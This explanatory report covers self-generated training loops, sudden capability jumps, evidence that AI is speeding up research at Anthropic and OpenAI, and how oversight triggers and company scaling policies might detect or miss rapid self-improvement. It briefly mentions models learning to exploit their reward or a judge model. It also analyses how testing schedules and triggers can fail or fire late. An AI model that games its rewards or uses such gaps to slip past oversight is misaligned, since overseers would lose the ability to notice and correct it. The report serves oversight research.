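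The change was gradual when they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute the eigenvalues (a standard set of characteristic numbers) of five-by-five grids of numbers. Answers within 1% counted as correct. The first model learned from 200,000 correct examples and got about 20% of new problems right. It then generated millions of examples for a new model. The verifier passed every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones.

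Without filtering, the new model did worse than the first, even when trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first had. Accuracy rose steadily as the verifier improved. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the first at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes about 54% of wrong answers. Such a verifier would raise the share of correct examples only from 20% to about 32%, so fairly weak selection was enough to help.

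Feng and colleagues say that 0.65 is close to the first model's error rate, as the theory predicts. But 20% accuracy implies an error rate of about 80%, so the match looks loose. The theory also assumes only two possible answers, whereas a predicted eigenvalue can be wrong in many ways or nearly right. The evidence for a sharp threshold therefore comes from the theory and the simulations that closely match it, not from the more realistic task.

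The experiments do show how much a good verifier can add. When the first model listed 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was correct 60% of the time, but its top choice was correct only 19% of the time. A verifier that always picked a correct answer when one was listed would therefore have raised accuracy from 19% to 60%.

A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and then compared ways of filtering them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to choose among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama-2's own choices worked better. Estimates of p* ranked these verifiers correctly, so a developer could use p* to compare verifiers before paying for training.

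Feng and colleagues studied only one round of filtering and training. Over several rounds, even a fixed verifier could produce a steep climb in accuracy. Suppose each new model is right as often as its filtered training data, and the verifier keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each round then triples the odds of a right answer, so a model that starts at 10% accuracy goes to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The gains are 15, 25, 25 and 15 points, so r would appear to fall from 1.7 to 1 and then to 0.6, although the loop worked the same way in every round.

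However, a verifier will probably become less reliable as training continues. Training on the wrong answers it passes teaches the model to produce more like them, so ψ rises, and the climb stops once the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar problem when their proposer learned to exploit its reward, and R-Zero's answer key became less accurate in each round. Exact verifiers such as Lean avoid this for the proofs they check, but they exist for few subjects.

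Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. All but two, in robotics and law, relied on automatic tests, exact answers, simulations or reproducing a published result. This pattern held after they accounted for how capable models already were in each field. A field could therefore see rapid gains soon after someone builds an inexpensive, accurate verifier for it, even if the underlying models have hardly changed.

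### The first few successes

A solver learns nothing from a problem while all its attempts fail. Once it succeeds a few times, training makes success more likely, which produces more successes to learn from. In the simplest case, each training step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Raising the success rate from 0.01% to 1% then takes about as long as raising it from 1% to 50%. A chart of the success rate would show a long flat line followed by a steep climb, even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

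Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced this pattern in a language model with 4 billion parameters. They adapted Manufactoria, an old online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model couldn't have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept only tapes containing a particular sequence of colours. The original model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

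The researchers tried three kinds of reward:

- When only a fully correct program earned a reward, the model made no progress.
- When each program earned credit for the share of test cases it passed, that share rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct.
- When the model trained with partial credit first and all-or-nothing rewards afterwards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

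Each training step included 768 attempts (16 at each of 48 puzzles). At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce one correct program about every 13 steps, which helps explain why progress was so slow at first. Saving correct programs and reusing them in later steps made the jump come sooner, but the climb after it was slower.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking". The term originally described networks that quickly memorised their training examples but only much later, and often suddenly, began to get new examples right. In the Manufactoria experiment, the model failed even its training puzzles until the jump, so the two may have different causes.

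*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the delay. It analyses training on a mixture of short and long tasks, in which the model learns the short ones first. If the next tasks are much harder, the model's few successes on them are mostly lucky guesses that teach it little. In that case, the paper's theorem predicts a long period of almost no reward, followed by a rapid rise to mastery. During the long period, the network's internal features gradually improve without yet affecting its score.

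These results are the best evidence that training can produce a sudden gain in a language model. But the jump depended on a lot of help from the researchers. Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Practice on pattern-recognition puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the original family, but practice on number puzzles of about the same difficulty did not.

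The new skill was also fairly narrow. In another experiment, the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. Afterwards, it solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems but fewer than 10% of the hardest ones. It could combine skills it had learned separately, such as handling both gravity and a moving box, but it almost always failed when a problem called for a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly.

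Sun and colleagues warn that averages over many problems can hide jumps like these, just as a chess program's rating can hide the sudden learning of a single skill. A jump on one family of problems wouldn't move a broad average by much, so a sudden rise in general ability would require many skills to cross their thresholds at about the same time, or one skill to enable many others.

The Manufactoria model trained on its own solutions, but researchers supplied the puzzles. A proposer might prevent long flat periods by setting problems that the solver can sometimes solve. That may be one reason Absolute Zero and R-Zero improved early in training.

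### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is probably the best-known example of a large gain from reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a large language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used fixed rules to reward it for correct final answers and for following a simple format. They didn't use a neural network as a judge because models tend to learn to exploit one during long training runs.

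The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The gain was large, but the base model could already solve nearly one problem in six, so it didn't start from zero.

One sudden jump in the training curve happened because the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200 of 10,400. Both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point. Someone who saw only the curve might have thought the model had discovered a new way to reason.

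The dispute is mostly about what Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment", which they describe as a distinct change in how the model reasoned. Partway through training, the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. In one example, it stopped in the middle of solving an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but the answers in which it did so weren't necessarily more accurate. They also argue that some of the growth in answer length may come from a flaw in GRPO, DeepSeek's update rule. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong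 answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This can make wrong answers longer without improving the model's reasoning.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" in 18 other models, some of which they had trained themselves. All were trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of the 18. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The question format partly explains its low starting score, but the result still shows that a model can improve greatly without this habit.

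Reinforcement learning can amplify the habit if the base model already has it. In one run, uses of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 17.0 per 1,000 tokens, then fell to 12.4. *SRPO* (2025) describes a separate run in which self-checking and backtracking gradually became more common. Kou and colleagues didn't trace DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, so they can't rule out a sudden change there. But their findings, together with Liu and colleagues' test of R1-Zero's base model, suggest that training strengthened an existing habit rather than creating a new one. Either way, training greatly improved accuracy.

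### Scores that hide progress

A jump may also come from the way researchers score a task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that is 80% reliable on each step completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Steady improvement on the individual steps therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise.

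*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models got larger. It showed that some of these jumps became smooth curves when scores gave partial credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, repeats the warning that scores with a threshold can create apparent jumps.

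Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. In a 2024 reply, Du, Zeng and colleagues reported that models stayed at chance level on some tasks until their loss fell below a particular value, even with continuous scores.

The Manufactoria experiments suggest that partial credit can reveal early progress without predicting a jump. In the problem family that the model eventually mastered, the share of test cases passed rose and then levelled off while almost no programs were fully correct. The same happened in the harder family, which the model never learned to solve. A developer would have had trouble telling from those early scores alone which family the model would master.

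When a model trains on data it generates, the score used to measure its progress often also determines its reward. If a verifier accepts only complete solutions, a model that gets 19 of 20 steps right gets no more reward than one that gets none right. An all-or-nothing score can therefore make steady progress look abrupt, and it can also delay learning and cause a real jump later.

A jump that is only in the score can still matter in practice, because a proof with one false step is invalid and a program that almost works may be useless. People who rely on complete solutions could see a sudden change even if the model's reliability on each step had improved smoothly.

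### Do improved systems get better at improving?

In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that reasoning models might have entered a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. He argued that much of the point of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was "to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When o1 found a correct answer after a long search, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train o1's successor, o3, on the shorter solution. Then o3 could reach similar answers more directly and use its own search on harder problems.

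Gwern compared watching successive OpenAI models to watching AlphaGo's rating climb. He thought this might explain why some of the company's staff had become so optimistic, since they might believe they had crossed the threshold into self-improvement. He added that a company could keep the intermediate models private, so outsiders would see only a large step at the end.

This was speculation about OpenAI's methods and beliefs, and Gwern himself had doubts. He wrote that this kind of training might raise test scores dramatically once, after which progress would return to its normal pace. He also doubted that the gains would spread far beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming, because few other tasks have a test of success as reliable as the rules of Go. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly during training, so the comparison with it is better evidence for a fast climb than for a sudden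 one.

Even if each model helps to train a better one, the models may not be getting better at making improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test of whether they are, which it calls recursive gain. A new system passes if its predecessor helped to produce it and it can make another comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Reaching an old level of performance with fewer resources isn't enough, because the next improvement might be just as hard. The paper gives one example that passes for several rounds in a row, a search procedure that organises its data as it works.

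*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The paper compares this problem to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones. It suggests that to cross a similar threshold, a language model would need to be able to form and use an accurate description of its own workings. This is a hypothesis, and the paper acknowledges that no existing measure of a language model's complexity could show how close a model is to the threshold.

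Two surveys from 2026, both with the main title *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, also find little evidence of sustained acceleration. In the September survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies don't establish reliably accelerating improvement. For the July survey, Chen, Wang and Qu reviewed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was strongest where the verifier was strongest. Formal proof checkers were the strongest verifiers, and models judging themselves were the weakest.

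A few rounds of recursive gain wouldn't show that the loop was continuing to accelerate. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation needn't make the next arrive sooner, and that limited computing power and the rising cost of checking new systems could slow later rounds. To detect sustained acceleration, researchers would need to track the size of each gain and the time and resources it took. AI companies hold much of that information, and Chen and colleagues note that their survey could cover only what those companies choose to publish.

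## Has AI-assisted development already sped up progress at the frontier?

Progress at two leading AI companies clearly sped up between late 2025 and November 2026, and AI's help with research probably explains much of the acceleration at one of them, Anthropic. No publicly documented jump comes close to ten years of earlier progress. It is also not publicly known how much of the gain came from self-generated training loops, because the published figures combine their effects with those of other causes.

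### Four months ahead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174, compared with the previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain equals about four months of progress. By AI Impacts' method, we should also subtract the time since Astra's release, which makes the lead smaller. A ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of more than 140 points.

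The new score was also slightly above the longer trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and a line rising from there at 14 points a year reaches 167 in November 2026. That puts Fable 5.2 seven points, or six months, ahead. If we start the line from o1, which scored 143 that December, the lead is about four months. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

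Small differences on this index deserve caution anyway. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166 points. The later figure is 169, and that 3-point difference is more than half the size of the step to Fable 5.2. A single score also hides differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, Astra got 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 got 167. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

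### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

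The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. From October 2025, scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

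Epoch AI's public scores are roughly consistent with the lower figure. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points in November 2025. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 20 points more, which is 1.4 times the usual yearly gain of 14. The close match may be luck, since Epoch changed its scoring method between the two scores.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have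 reached a different number.

Anthropic had made a more modest claim in its public August report, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR calculated a multiple of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. The public statement was literally true of that indicator, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

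### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict unseen text from its own code after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The results are log-perplexities, the logarithm of the perplexity used in the model-collapse experiments, so lower is better.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms of perplexity, as is usual, the models' uncertainty about each token was equivalent to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely options.

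*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The multiple is so large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It had fallen much faster before that, dropping 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year at most, so the 2026 rate is at most about twice that earlier rate. Over the four years from 2022, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of about 0.06 a year, and the 2026 rate is between two and three times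 that.

The measurement has problems too. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made in 2024. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. AI may also have written some of the test code, which could make that code unusually easy for models trained on similar code to predict.

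### A jump or a faster rate?

Fable 5.2's score alone can't show whether progress jumped once or moved to a faster pace, because four months at double the old rate would also put the score about 5 points above the old trend. The difference would be clear a year later, when the lead would be 19 points if the faster pace had continued but still 5 after a single jump.

METR's assessment and the loss curve cover longer periods, and both look more like changes in rate. The index had sped up once before, in 2024.

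| Measure | Start of the faster period | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's internal index | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The multiples aren't comparable. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss barely changed, so a sevenfold change in one measure could correspond to a much smaller change in the other. The different dates also suggest more than one cause.

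Measured in years of earlier progress, these changes are still modest. Anthropic's models made about two years of progress in one, which puts them about a year ahead of their earlier trend. By November, OpenAI's loss was between four and five years ahead of its earlier trend, which is the closest any of these changes comes to a break in the trend. The data all describe finished models, so they can't show whether any skill rose steeply within a training run.

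### Three ways that models help to make models

A company can train a new model on text or solutions that an older one wrote. It can use reinforcement learning on tasks that a model created, as Absolute Zero and R-Zero do. Or it can have AI systems write the training software, run experiments and suggest better methods. Only the first two are self-generated training loops, because the third produces code and ideas rather than training data for the next model. The July survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* makes a similar distinction, describing gains from AI research as building up across many systems rather than within a single one.

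Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation for the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI says the speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and to the shift to reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model typically learns from solutions it wrote itself, so this is the best public evidence that a self-generated loop has changed the pace at the frontier. But the evidence is mostly about timing, and it doesn't distinguish the effect of tasks written by people from that of tasks written by models. In another analysis, Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, which is what we'd expect if it came from such a loop.

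Reinforcement learning can't directly explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. If OpenAI used model-written text in pretraining, that text could have contributed to the fall, although the experiments on repeated self-training suggest that it would have needed good filtering. More compute or better methods, whether found by people or AI systems, could also have lowered the loss, and the curve would look the same whichever of these was the cause.

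METR comes closest to quantifying the effect. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). That figure covers all of AI's help combined, and none of these estimates separates the gains from model-made data, model-made tasks and AI research.

### Evidence that the loop is closing

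METR's estimate is the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, didn't account for Anthropic's acceleration. They also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Pachocki expects something similar at OpenAI and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

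The companies' own figures also suggest a speedup but are harder to interpret. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly writing over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software. According to a July research note by METR (2026), Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had increased the amount of merged code eightfold, and its staff estimated that they were about four times as productive. Four of 18 employees thought Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

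A team can write eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of them spent on coding. If AI made the coding instant, the project would still take five weeks, so the team could finish at most twice as many projects. Any further increase in code would have to come from writing more code per project, for example to test ideas that weren't worth the effort before. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold figure implies a much smaller research speed-up, though not all of his colleagues agree with his model.

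Staff surveys have their own problems. Anthropic used one in February 2026 to argue that its models couldn't yet automate research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so such surveys could understate the effect as easily as exaggerate it.

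When agents work alone, the measured gains have been small. In a test described in its July note, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest that people had already worked on for a long time. It estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. Agents did better than people on budgets below a crossover point somewhere between $0 and $3,000, and worse above it. Even at $3,000, people would have gained only about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 clearly did. Current models are stronger still, and the test didn't cover people and agents working together, which is how most of this research happens.

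### Evidence for compute, money and people

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of OpenAI's loss curve in *gw's Shortform*. The bend in the curve coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the product of two years of research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. In gw's account, it fixed the problem around March 2026, applied the research done in the meantime, and then used its accumulated computing power for a few larger runs. The timing is consistent with this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put a very large training run at three or four months.

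gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out. That seems reasonable for OpenAI, because a stall followed by catching up would produce just the flat stretch and steep fall in the data. It wouldn't rule out some help from AI with the research. It also says nothing about Anthropic, where METR had other evidence.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI concludes that AI progress is "dominated by scale". But compute growth at a constant rate can explain only why scores keep rising, not why they began to rise faster.

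Revenue creates another feedback loop, which doesn't depend on AI doing research. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to build still better models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in May 2026 that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026.

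METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, before AI's share grew. AI can also be the main reason that progress sped up while compute, spending and human research still produce most of it. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that added help would be 1.2. AI's added help would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, but everything else would still account for 60% of the total. With METR's lower multiple of 1.4, everything else would account for 77%.

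OpenAI's next few models will partly test gw's explanation. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate, a year at the average rate since 2022, and nearly three years at the rate before February 2026. If the loss falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up its delayed research and spare compute, gw was probably right. If it doesn't slow, larger training runs could still be responsible, and we'd need to know how much compute each run used and whether people or AI found each improvement.

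## Could a sudden gain serve as a trigger for oversight?

An oversight trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that starts extra testing, a pause or an outside review. A sudden gain in ability makes a poor trigger on its own, because people can measure it only once the more capable model exists. Laws and company policies mostly rely instead on training compute, fixed levels of ability or the overall pace of progress. The experiments on self-generated training loops suggest some earlier signals, though outsiders could check few of them today.

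### What a trigger needs

A trigger works best if someone outside the company can check the measure behind it. The parties should agree on the threshold in advance, so that they don't have to argue about it when a product is ready for release. The trigger has to go off early enough to leave time to act. False alarms should be rare, since each one costs money and makes people less likely to respond to the next.

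A trigger sensitive enough to catch real gains can also be set off by noise. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of 500 questions after every round of training, and agrees to call in reviewers if any score rises by more than 5 points. When scores are near 50%, two scores from an unchanged model typically differ by about 3 points by chance, so the model would gain more than 5 points on about 6% of tests. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 69% per round. Raising the threshold to 10 points cuts this to under 2%, but the trigger would then miss a gain like the 5.5 points that R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model made in its first round.

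A trigger based on jumps also misses slow gains. A model that improves by 4 points per release, with four releases a year, never sets off a 10-point trigger but gains 32 points in two years. If the concern is what a model can do, its current level matters more than how quickly it got there, and speed matters mainly because it determines how long people have to respond.

Overseers may have very little time after a jump. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a jump triggered a review of that length, the developer could keep using the new model throughout, unless the agreement also required it to stop.

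### How far apart can the tests be?

Testing at fixed steps of compute can catch a capability gain while it is under way. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

How often a developer needs to test depends on B, the steepness of the S-curve that scores tend to follow as compute grows. Going from 10% to 90% of the rise takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, which is log₂(81)/B, or about 6.3/B, doublings. If a developer tests at every doubling, this part of the rise spans about six tests when B = 1 and about three when B = 2. Above B = 6.3, it takes less than one doubling and can fall between two tests.

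| Steepness B | Tests during the rise, at every doubling | At every fourfold step | At every sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

These are averages, and a number below 1 is the chance that at least one test falls within the rise. For example, if a run uses a constant number of machines with B = 8 and the rise is half complete on day 10, the rise would be 5% complete at a test on day 7 and 94% complete at a test on day 14.

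Single skills can rise much more steeply than suggested by the value of 1.7 that Khatri and colleagues measured, which looks manageable if tests come at every doubling. They fitted average scores on many mathematics problems and left out the earliest, fastest part of training. On the Manufactoria puzzles, a model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then shot up, so tests at steps 100, 200 and 400 would all have shown almost no success.

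Tests scheduled at multiples of training compute also get further apart in time. On a constant number of machines, each doubling takes as long as all the training before it, so the longest gaps come at the end, when the model is most capable. Limiting the number of days between tests would fix this. Google DeepMind's first framework had a similar rule, with a test after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

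### False alarms from opponents and scores

Self-play makes win rates an unreliable basis for a trigger. Suppose a developer agrees to raise an alarm whenever a new version wins more than 90% of its games against the previous one. In a game where strategies beat each other in a circle, the alarm can go off for every new version even though the fourth plays exactly like the first. KataGo's repeated jumps in win rate against its latest adversary were also misleading, because the program remained easy to exploit. A fixed set of outside opponents that no version has trained against would give a better measure.

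With an all-or-nothing score, it is less clear what counts as a false alarm. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, raising reliability per step from 90% to 95% triples the success rate. An alarm set off by that increase is false if the trigger is meant to detect a change in how fast the model learns, but correct if it is meant to detect when the model becomes useful for, say, writing working attack software. Whoever designs the trigger has to choose between these purposes beforehand.

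The test conditions have to stay fixed too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when its developers doubled the maximum length of its answers, and a trigger based only on accuracy would have gone off.

### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute avoids most of these problems, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the California law, large developers must publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments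 when they release a new frontier model.

These laws do cover much of the compute in a self-generated training loop. The AI Act's introductory text counts compute used to generate synthetic data, and California's law counts compute used for reinforcement learning.

However, the amount of compute is a poor guide to what a loop will achieve. The Stratego program Ataraxos became far stronger than an earlier program at about 1/500th of the training cost, so a compute threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker one. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a threshold set at the frontier will be only a tenth of the frontier 17 months later, and every leading model will exceed it. Such a threshold still helps to decide which companies the law covers, but it can't identify when a loop begins to behave differently.

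### What the companies' frameworks measure

In their own frameworks, companies try to measure the feared outcome more directly, by describing what a model can do for AI research or how fast research is going. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is too ambiguous to use alone. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only to AI that improves them fully autonomously.

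| Framework | Threshold for ability | Threshold for pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |

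OpenAI also set a lower threshold, at which a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. In its framework, OpenAI described the measure of pace as a lagging indicator, one that changes only after the event.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the most precise definition of a faster pace. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

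This threshold would probably trigger oversight late. If compute still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that researchers' speed and compute for experiments matter about equally, so algorithmic progress speeds up with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to double overall progress. If they worked four times as fast, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. A threshold on researchers' speed would trigger oversight sooner, but most estimates of that speed come from staff surveys.

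Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically stop anything either. The company plans to keep thorough logs of its AI development, have AI search them for signs of trouble, and carry out ambitious security research. If it heavily redacts its next risk report, an outside reviewer has to see the private version and gets 30 days to comment. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risks are contained.

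Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter, at least on paper. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026, partly because competitors had made no such promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, notes that the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also left room for judgement by letting the company release a model under its existing safeguards while the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

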